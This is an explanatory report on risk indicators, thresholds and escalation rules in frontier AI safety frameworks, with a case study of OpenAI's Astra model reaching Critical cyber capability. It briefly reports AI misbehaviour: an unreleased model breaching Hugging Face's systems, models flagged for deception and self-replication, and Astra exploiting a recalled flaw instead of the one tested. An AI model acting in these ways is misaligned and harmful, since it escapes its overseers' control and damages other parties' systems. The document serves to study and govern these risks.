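# Key risk indicators and escalation thresholds for frontier AI developers

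## What a risk indicator is and who acts on it

A key risk indicator is a measurement that an organisation tracks because it rises or falls with a risk. Banks have used such indicators for decades. For example, a lender watches the share of borrowers who are a month behind on their payments, because that share tends to rise before losses do. Finding good indicators is harder for the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers. The harms that worry them most, such as a small group getting expert help with a biological weapon, are rare or have never happened, so there is no record of past losses to learn from. Developers instead measure something related to the harm. A typical indicator is the share of tasks that a new model solves on a test of hacking ability.

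A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. For example, if a company trains its model to refuse requests for attack code and then pays people to trick it into answering, the share of attempts that the safeguard stops is a key control indicator. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, proposed in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that developers pair key risk indicators with key control indicators.

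A measurement has no effect unless someone has to act on it. A limit is the reading at which the company must take a stated action. For example, it might have to hold a model back from release if the model solves 60% of hacking tasks. A trigger level is a lower reading that serves as an early warning and starts a closer review. At 40%, for instance, outside experts might begin testing the model by hand. An escalation rule sets out who must be told of the reading, who decides and what happens next. For example, the head of testing might have to tell the chief executive within a day, and the chief executive might need the board's consent to release the model.

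Trigger levels already exist in practice, though under other names. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, the automated tests have "indicative thresholds". These are scores that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. A high score sends the model to reviewers, who weigh the score with other evidence before deciding whether the model has reached that level.

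Leading indicators, such as a rising hacking score, change before harm occurs. Lagging indicators, such as the number of customers the company has caught running cyberattacks, record harm or misuse that has already begun. OpenAI uses both labels to describe the point at which AI could fully automate AI research. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, and the lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anyone who waited to confirm the lagging indicator would learn of the acceleration months after it started.

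### The frontier safety framework

Developers write most of these commitments into a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

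Under this approach, a company must have certain protections in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. This lets the company prepare for abilities that no model yet has, without putting every safeguard in place today. Part of this approach has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. METR notes that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. That last requirement is sensible, because a company whose model has passed every threshold in its policy has no threshold left to monitor.

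### Three things that people call thresholds

The word "threshold" causes a lot of confusion in this field because people use it for a level of risk, a level of capability and an amount of computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, explains how these differ in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

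A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A capability threshold describes an ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

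Compute is the easiest risk indicator to measure, but the least reliable guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers build a risky model with less compute, so a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models. It can also give testers too many large, harmless models to evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using compute as a first filter at most.

Risk is what everyone actually cares about, and the obstacle there is arithmetic. Take an invented estimate of the deaths that a model might add each year through biological attacks:

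added deaths per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

If there are 10 attempts a year, 5% get past the safeguards, the chance of success rises by 2 percentage points and each success causes 5,000 deaths, the formula gives 50 expected additional deaths a year. But nobody knows the number of attempts. One attempt a year would give 5 deaths and 100 would give 500, and the other factors are not much more certain. Aviation has long records of failures for estimating such factors, but frontier AI has few, and its failures may take forms that nobody has seen.

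A capability test helps estimate only one of the four factors, the rise in the chance of success, but a company can run it within a week. That is the main reason companies mostly use capability, as nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison do. This seems to me a reasonable choice for a developer that has to decide soon, but it hides a judgement about the likely harm. Whoever decided that help to novices is the ability that matters had some view, perhaps unspoken, of how many novices would try and how bad the results would be.

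Risk also depends on how a model is released, which capability doesn't measure. The same model is more dangerous as a free download than behind a service that monitors its users. Companies therefore add a second test. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a model that crosses a capability threshold must then meet a standard for the risk that remains after safeguards. This second test covers probability and severity, but mostly in words rather than numbers. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with the Californian and European rules, sets the severity threshold far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion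 in losses from one incident. Both documents specify a severity but not a maximum acceptable probability, so neither contains a full risk threshold.

### What a complete entry contains

A board can use an indicator only if these are written down: its definition, data source, owner, frequency, trigger level, limit, action, and the name or post of the person who can waive that action. The entry below is invented, including its numbers and job titles.

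| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of 50 unpublished hacking tasks that the newest model solves without human help, with its safety refusals switched off |
| Data source | Logs of the automated test |
| Owner | Head of capability testing |
| Frequency | Every four weeks during training, and again before any release |
| Trigger level | 40% |
| Limit | 60% |
| Action | At 40%, the owner tells the safety advisory group within two working days and outside experts begin testing. At 60%, release stops until the group has reviewed the safeguards, and the chief executive and the board's safety committee hear within 24 hours |
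| Who can waive it | The board's safety committee, in writing, for at most 30 days |

A risk indicator's definition has to state the test conditions, because they affect the score. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task, for example, looks less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, gives them the best available supporting software, and still treats any single result as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do.

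The gap between the trigger level and the limit has to cover both chance error in the score and the model's progress between tests. With only 50 tasks, and treating each as an independent trial, a score can easily fall 14 percentage points below the model's true rate. A model that scores 40% may have a true rate of 54%. If it gains another six points before the next test, it reaches the limit of 60% while its latest recorded score is still 40%. In this example, the gap needs to be at least about 20 points. A company that tested every three months would need a wider gap.

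Naming the person who can waive the action makes clear who decides on exceptions, though it may also look like an invitation to make them. Companies make exceptions anyway when launches run late, and if the entry names nobody, whoever is present decides.

Published policies rarely fill in all eight parts. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, comes closest. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or any public release. METR records that the engineering team must tell the company's leaders and board immediately, and that the board must approve any rise in the threshold. The policy covers the definition, source, owner, timing, trigger level and action, but omits a higher reading at which work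 must stop and a rule on who may grant a one-off exception.

Other companies set numerical limits but specify little else, or describe their indicators without numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a nonprofit's scorecard of AI companies, lists two limits at xAI. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model states what it believes to be false. The 1-in-20 figure is a control indicator, since it measures whether refusals work. The MASK figure shows that a numerical limit can be loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Anthropic's policy at the time defined its indicators mainly in words. One was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons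 of mass destruction.

In an earlier edition of the same scorecard, from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave five developers between 50% and 90% for defining risk thresholds in words and between 0% and 75% for defining them in numbers. No developer got more than 10% for tracking changes in risk outside the company.

A company can also measure a risk without setting a limit on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that scores each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards but sets no limit for the second score. The graders gave the developer 6% for its control indicators. It would be unfair to blame all of this on reluctance, because the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford, found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

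### From the test team to the board

In most frameworks, the team that ran the test reports a worrying result to a safety officer or advisory group, which passes it to the chief executive and in some cases to the board. OpenAI published an unusually detailed version of this chain in 2025. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

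OpenAI's advisory group cannot block anything, however. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But under the framework, no indicator reading requires anyone to tell the board. The escalation rule stops at the chief executive, so OpenAI relies on directors to ask. The fast track for urgent risks also runs to the advisory group and the leadership, and it sets no deadline in hours or days.

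Other companies arrange the chain differently. At Amazon, according to METR, testers report a crossed threshold to the executive in charge of building the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The executive in charge of building the model has the most to lose from a delay. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, but a working group chooses which issues reach them. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist.

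OpenAI's chain may also have changed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which sits at the bottom of the chain, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains. OpenAI was still using the thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the highest level, Critical, for cybersecurity.

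Outsiders mostly don't know what directors see. No frontier developer appears to have published its board's risk dashboard, the regular page of indicators and readings that a bank's directors would expect. Magic again comes closest, because its policy requires a staff member to give the board the models' current benchmark scores every quarter and a report on how the policy is going. OpenAI promises its board committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't list measurements or set a schedule. Most indicators that outsiders discuss for AI boards are therefore candidates, meaning that somebody has proposed them or that a reader can infer them from public rules. A company may well track a candidate indicator in private, but nobody outside can check the reading or learn who receives it.

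## SaferAI's proposal: paired indicators for risk and for safeguards

In February 2025, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and four co-authors, most of them at SaferAI, proposed a way to work out how much protection a dangerous ability calls for. Their paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation. Under this proposal, a company first states how much risk it will accept. It then estimates which test score would push the risk past that level, and how strong its safeguards must be to keep the risk below it.

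### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as the yearly probability of a given loss. If nobody can quantify the loss, they accept the probability of a described scenario, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI had no such regulator, so they asked companies to set and document a tolerance themselves, after consulting the public.

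A risk model then describes, step by step, how the harm would happen and gives each step a probability. For example, a criminal gang that wants to plant malware in a large company has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, get in and avoid detection. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks an AI model would have to complete to raise the gang's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The model's score on those tasks becomes the key risk indicator, which is linked to real-world events in a way that most benchmarks are not.

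The control indicator comes last. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a stated minimum. A company that can't meet the minimum must pause development until it can.

The paper contains one full example, which its authors call fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a public test of hacking tasks, the company must maintain security level 3, on a scale of protection against theft from the research organisation RAND. The purpose is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues don't show a calculation behind these figures, but a simple one with invented probabilities makes the logic clear:

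yearly chance of $500 million in damage = chance that someone steals the model × chance that the thieves then cause the damage

Suppose a model that scores 60% would give thieves a 10% chance of causing that much damage. To keep the overall chance of that damage below 1% a year, the chance of theft has to stay below 10% a year. If a later model scores 80% and would give thieves a 40% chance, the chance of theft has to stay below 2.5% a year, so the company needs better security to stay within the same tolerance.

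Any two of risk tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the worst outcomes, so in practice capability is the main thing they can adjust. Limiting capability, however, conflicts with developers' business of making models more capable.

The Cybench example leaves out customers, who can misuse a model without stealing it. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a company divides among the capabilities it wants to develop, and it can be divided among routes to harm in the same way. If the company set aside half of its 1% for misuse by customers, the permitted chance of theft would drop from 10% to 5%. The company would also need another control indicator to measure how well its safeguards prevent that misuse.

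Once the thresholds are set, the company has to test often enough to notice when a model crosses one. Campos and colleagues want tests at set increases in the computing power used for training and also at fixed time intervals, because better tools can raise a finished model's score. Testers should try as hard to get a high score as real attackers would, and outsiders should check their methods. Most of the other work can happen before the final training run, since companies can forecast from earlier models' performance which thresholds the next one will cross. Starting early leaves time for security improvements, which take a long time, and keeps people from having to choose a limit in the week of a launch.

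### Containment, deployment and assurance

Campos and colleagues divide control indicators into three kinds. One kind, containment indicators, measures how hard it is to steal the model or gain unauthorised access to it. Continuous measurements of security are hard to find, so Campos and colleagues accept graded levels like RAND's if outside auditors confirm them.

Deployment indicators measure how well safeguards prevent misuse and accidents once people are using the model. A company might track the bypass rate on a standard set of attacks, or count the successful bypasses by its users each month. The monthly count can be misleading because it falls both when safeguards improve and when the company gets worse at detecting bypasses.

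Assurance indicators are for models that are already capable of serious harm. A capability test can't show that such a model is safe, so the company needs positive evidence that it won't cause the harm. One suggested indicator is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a set standard of accuracy. It is hard to say what share would be enough, since dangerous behaviour could depend on the components that nobody understands. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that gives strong guarantees for large language models, so companies don't yet know how to meet this requirement.

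The paper also calls for risk indicators outside the company, such as growth in the use of language models for cybercrime. The 10% chance of damage in the invented calculation applies to thieves with today's tools. Better tools could double it to 20% even if the model and its score stayed the same, and the company would then have to halve the chance of theft. Another outside indicator is how close freely downloadable models have come to the company's own.

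### How published policies compare with the scheme

In December 2025 SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' policies against the scheme in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which they have since revised. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best available practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

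These totals need some caution. SaferAI was grading companies against its own proposal, and it had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational. They scored whether a policy contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, so a policy with a clear but dangerously high limit could score well.

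Defining the two kinds of indicator accounts for just under 10% of the total score, so the individual criteria are more informative here.

| What the policy should contain | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance with numbers for both probability and severity | 0% | 12 of 12 |
| Numerical thresholds for risk indicators | 25% | 8 of 12 |
| Risk indicators outside the company | 50% | 10 of 12 |
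| Numerical containment thresholds | 50% | 11 of 12 |
| Numerical deployment thresholds | 10% | 12 of 12 |
| Assurance indicators | 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Reasons why each pair keeps risk within the tolerance | 50% | 6 of 12 |
| A halt to development if safeguards fall short | 50% | 3 of 12 |

Google DeepMind comes closest to a working pair. For its misuse risks, it matches capability thresholds to RAND security levels and explains the choice. Companies do much worse on safeguards against misuse. The researchers found no measurable deployment threshold anywhere, such as a bypass rate below 1%. That seems slightly harsh on xAI, whose 1-in-20 limit is measurable. But the Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that xAI had not connected its numbers to any threat scenario or particular safeguard, so readers of the policy can't tell which protections a bad result would trigger.

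Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, both matched their capability thresholds with safeguards, but didn't clearly link their mostly verbal indicators to specific tests. Anthropic's security standard, for example, was to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights. The companies may have made these links internally, since OpenAI does set indicative test scores in advance. But an outsider who saw a test result couldn't tell whether the model had crossed a threshold.

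Some companies have also removed numbers they once published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that Google DeepMind's policy once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research. The next version refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, which the company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded on hacking tests. The final policy came out in August without those thresholds. The researchers found no clear justification for the removals in the revised policies, though there can be good reasons to drop a badly chosen number.

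### Weak data and the case for judgement

The biggest difficulty with the proposal is the quality of the risk models. In the calculation above, the 10% chance that thieves cause the damage is invented. A real estimate would come from experts who have never seen the event happen. If the true chance of damage after a theft were 30%, a company that allowed a 10% chance of theft would face a 3% risk, three times its tolerance. The company would still meet its target for the control indicator, and its indicators would not reveal the error.

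Campos and colleagues concede that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI harms would occur, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk within the tolerance. But they argue that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they choose safeguards, and that stating the level lets other people see and dispute it. In the short term, they would settle for scenarios described in words with rough probabilities while researchers improve the risk models.

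SaferAI has since tried to make those improvements. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used panels of experts to turn test scores into risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) went further. It started with estimates of the harm from cyberattacks without AI, then adjusted the attack steps according to models' scores on hacking tests. It combined the results in a Bayesian network, a model made of linked probabilities, and examined which estimates contributed most to the uncertainty. Language models produced some of the estimates.

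This work usefully makes the guesses explicit, but they remain guesses until someone can compare them with real attacks. The difficulty remained in September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, found that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons still lacked the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. SaferAI's reply is therefore a good argument for writing assumptions down, but a weaker one for relying on the resulting thresholds.

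Some developers doubt that fixed tests are the right tool. Anthropic, for example, has said it prefers the flexibility of affirmative cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. A fixed test can mislead because a model may score well if the answers leaked into its training data, or badly if the testers gave it poor tools. A written case can take both problems into account. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), who used to work at a frontier lab, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk behind it.

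Campos and colleagues want open-ended testing for dangers that the risk model missed, and they want the thresholds revised when testers find one. For example, a model that can read very long documents might help with a biological weapon by using material that the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. Their assurance indicators also require positive evidence of safety, much as a written safety case does.

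The remaining disagreement is mostly about who judges a company's case for launching a model. If the company judges its own case, outsiders have little to check. A fixed score can help even when it is a crude measure of danger, because crossing it could oblige the company to write the case and submit it to someone with no stake in the launch.

### Yellow and red lines

A Chinese scheme from July 2025 puts more weight on early warning. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator and a red line marks an intolerable outcome. The two lines create three zones:

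| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The red line is a limit in the sense used here. The yellow line is stricter than an ordinary trigger level because crossing it calls for stronger safeguards as well as a closer look. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends starting extra oversight as a model approaches the yellow line.

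Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, against the red and yellow lines. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and several reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. Those results are now old, and in August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that risk indices on Concordia AI's separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

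For most of the models, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Such uncertainty is likely whenever a threshold depends on difficult tests, so an escalation rule needs to cover it. It is safer to treat the model as yellow until there is better evidence. Otherwise a company could avoid the stronger safeguards by running tests too weak to settle the question.

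The zones are easier for a board to read than SaferAI's pairs, and outsiders can apply the same lines to every company's models. But the call for "stronger safeguards" leaves open how much stronger they must be, which a control indicator would specify. SaferAI's pairs have no separate warning level, so a company adopting them would have to add one. The two schemes could be combined fairly easily by putting a yellow line below each risk threshold and setting a required safeguard level at both.

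A later version of the Chinese scheme shows why the safeguard indicators matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme's lines for models whose weights anyone can download. Tse and colleagues wrote it at Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer for which the Future of Life Institute had found no public policy a year earlier. Many yellow-zone safeguards, such as checking who the users are and filtering their requests, stop working once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should cross the threshold at a lower level of capability. The same conclusion follows from SaferAI's three-way relationship, because if the tolerance stays fixed and the safeguards weaken, the permitted capability has to fall.

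In the yellow zone, staged release or access for vetted users replaces full release. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through an online service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by "holistic judgment", weighing the model's capability, its likely users, the setting and society's ability to absorb harm, with no separate test for each factor. Two careful reviewers could therefore put a model in different zones based on the same test results.

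## OpenAI's Astra model: capability tests approaching and crossing a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its new model, Astra, had reached the highest capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It had rated every earlier model below that level. OpenAI published much of what it measured and what it stopped, so the case shows in unusual detail how a developer uses capability scores as an early warning.

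### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

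In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. First, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. Second, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a goal.

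Neither condition is a score, so someone has to judge, for example, how many systems count as "many". The Safety Advisory Group makes that judgement, though the chief executive has the final say and a board committee oversees both. When a model seems close to Critical, the group may order deeper studies, but no test result requires it to. Under the framework, recommendations should also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours partial pauses over complete ones.

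### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments with the release, which could also have violated state law. OpenAI denied the accusation. The company later rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High too.

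OpenAI first warned publicly about Astra on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After several days of tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI did not say in its post whether it had told its board.

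Some work on Astra continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that some training and testing already met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That run restarted on August 28.

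On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that these functions would help defenders but could also make attackers more effective without the right safeguards.

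### The evidence for Critical

Even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns partial credit for partial progress.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI doubted that number because Astra might have learned about the older flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw being tested, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to attack instead. This kind of memory is still dangerous to anyone who runs outdated software. But the Critical threshold concerns unpublished flaws, and a test that rewards memory provides little evidence of what a model can do with those.

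OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text. It also found and used two flaws that the test's builders didn't know about.

The most direct evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

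Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. On FrontierCyber, its set of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

This evidence doesn't fully fit the definition of Critical, because OpenAI's experts described success against two hardened systems and the definition requires "many". Calling the model Critical was still a sensible precaution, since any test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. But another committee could have rated the model High on the same results, especially if a Critical rating would have prevented a launch.

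### Why a perfect score is a poor warning

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, advertised that the model "saturates" ExploitBench. This makes the test less useful to a board as a risk indicator, because a score of 100% doesn't show how far Astra's ability exceeds the hardest task. A successor twice as capable would also score 100%. If a board tracked only this score, progress would appear to stop just as the risk became serious.

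Saturation had already broken the record once. OpenAI retired both of the tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because they no longer distinguished between strong models. A chart of those scores would end before Astra. The tests that replaced them differ greatly in how much room they leave:

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Programs fully analysed without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
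| CyScenarioBench | Long attack tasks completed at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Sandbox Bench | Attacks on software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra scored close to the maximum on SRE-Bench the first time the benchmark appeared in an OpenAI system card. FrontierCyber is much more useful for tracking a trend because Astra still failed most of it. A company needs to have a harder test ready before its models reach the top of the current one, and to run both tests on at least one model so that the trend lines overlap.

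The scores also have to be measured under comparable conditions. CyScenarioBench looks nearly saturated if one success per task is enough, but much less so if every attempt counts. The scoring of refusals can matter even more. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%, so a board could see Astra as below or above the threshold depending on which score it received.

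OpenAI also changed the scoring and equipment for ExploitBench after GPT-5.6 Sol's launch, which raised scores slightly, and replaced the grader on another hacking test. Such changes are often improvements, but they make scores harder to compare across models. Developers can fix this by rerunning the previous model after each change, so that any difference between the two scores comes from the models.

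A score's margin of error helps show whether a rise could be chance. If each FrontierCyber challenge is an independent trial, Astra's 38% has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% has a margin of about 5. The gain of 23 points is far too large to be chance. Sandbox Bench has only 22 tasks, so Astra's score on it has a margin of about 21 points, and a small change could easily be chance. These margins cover only chance, and the real uncertainty could be larger if tasks are similar or an answer leaked.

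Finally, a board needs an estimate of when the score will reach its limit. Suppose that testers ran the two models on FrontierCyber four months apart and the board's limit was 60% (both figures are invented). The score rose by 23 points and is now 22 points below the limit, so at the same pace it would get there in just under four months. The slowest rise within the scores' margins of error, from 20% to 32%, would put the crossing about nine months away, and the fastest, from 10% to 44%, less than two. The company should therefore forecast a crossing in two to nine months and plan its safeguards for two. It should also update the forecast after every test, partly because progress may not follow a straight line.

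For some biology tests, OpenAI reports scores alongside indicative thresholds. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for Astra, and the indicative threshold for Critical is 0.60. On a related test about viruses used in gene therapy, the two models scored 0.529 and 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A board can see that Astra moved closer to the threshold on the first test but not on the second. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, and it set the first one partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It gave no comparable thresholds for the cyber tests, so a chart of Astra's hacking scores could not show how close the model was to one.

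### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

OpenAI's warning on August 7 worked as a trigger level, although the framework doesn't explicitly define one. A "cannot rule out" trigger is attractive because it reverses the usual burden of proof. Work without the stronger protections stops until somebody shows that the model is below the threshold, rather than continuing until somebody proves that the model is dangerous. OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those days developing a Critical model under weaker protections.

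However, the trigger depends heavily on the tests behind it. A saturated test can't rule out much, so it tends to set the trigger off early. A test that gives the model poor tools or too little time delays the trigger, because the model fails and the company wrongly concludes that it is safe. Without a stated standard for ruling out a capability level, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI acted promptly on Astra or should have acted on an earlier version.

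A board could fix this by deciding in advance what evidence would rule out Critical capability. For example, it might require that the model fail on every hardened target even when outside testers give it full tools and several days of computing time. If the testers couldn't finish by a set date, the company would treat the model as Critical, so it couldn't remain at "cannot rule out" indefinitely.

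The larger weakness is timing, because by August 7 Astra already existed and OpenAI staff were using it internally. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, argued that a developer must track risks "long before they become problems". The complaint was about persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the framework, but it applies equally to hacking. With a forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models, OpenAI could have started the security work before training a model that might be Critical.

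Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, provides an earlier warning by setting an alert threshold below its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels." The alert should leave enough time to prepare before a later model reaches the critical level. In the first version of the policy, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to run tests for each sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It also planned tests for every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run.

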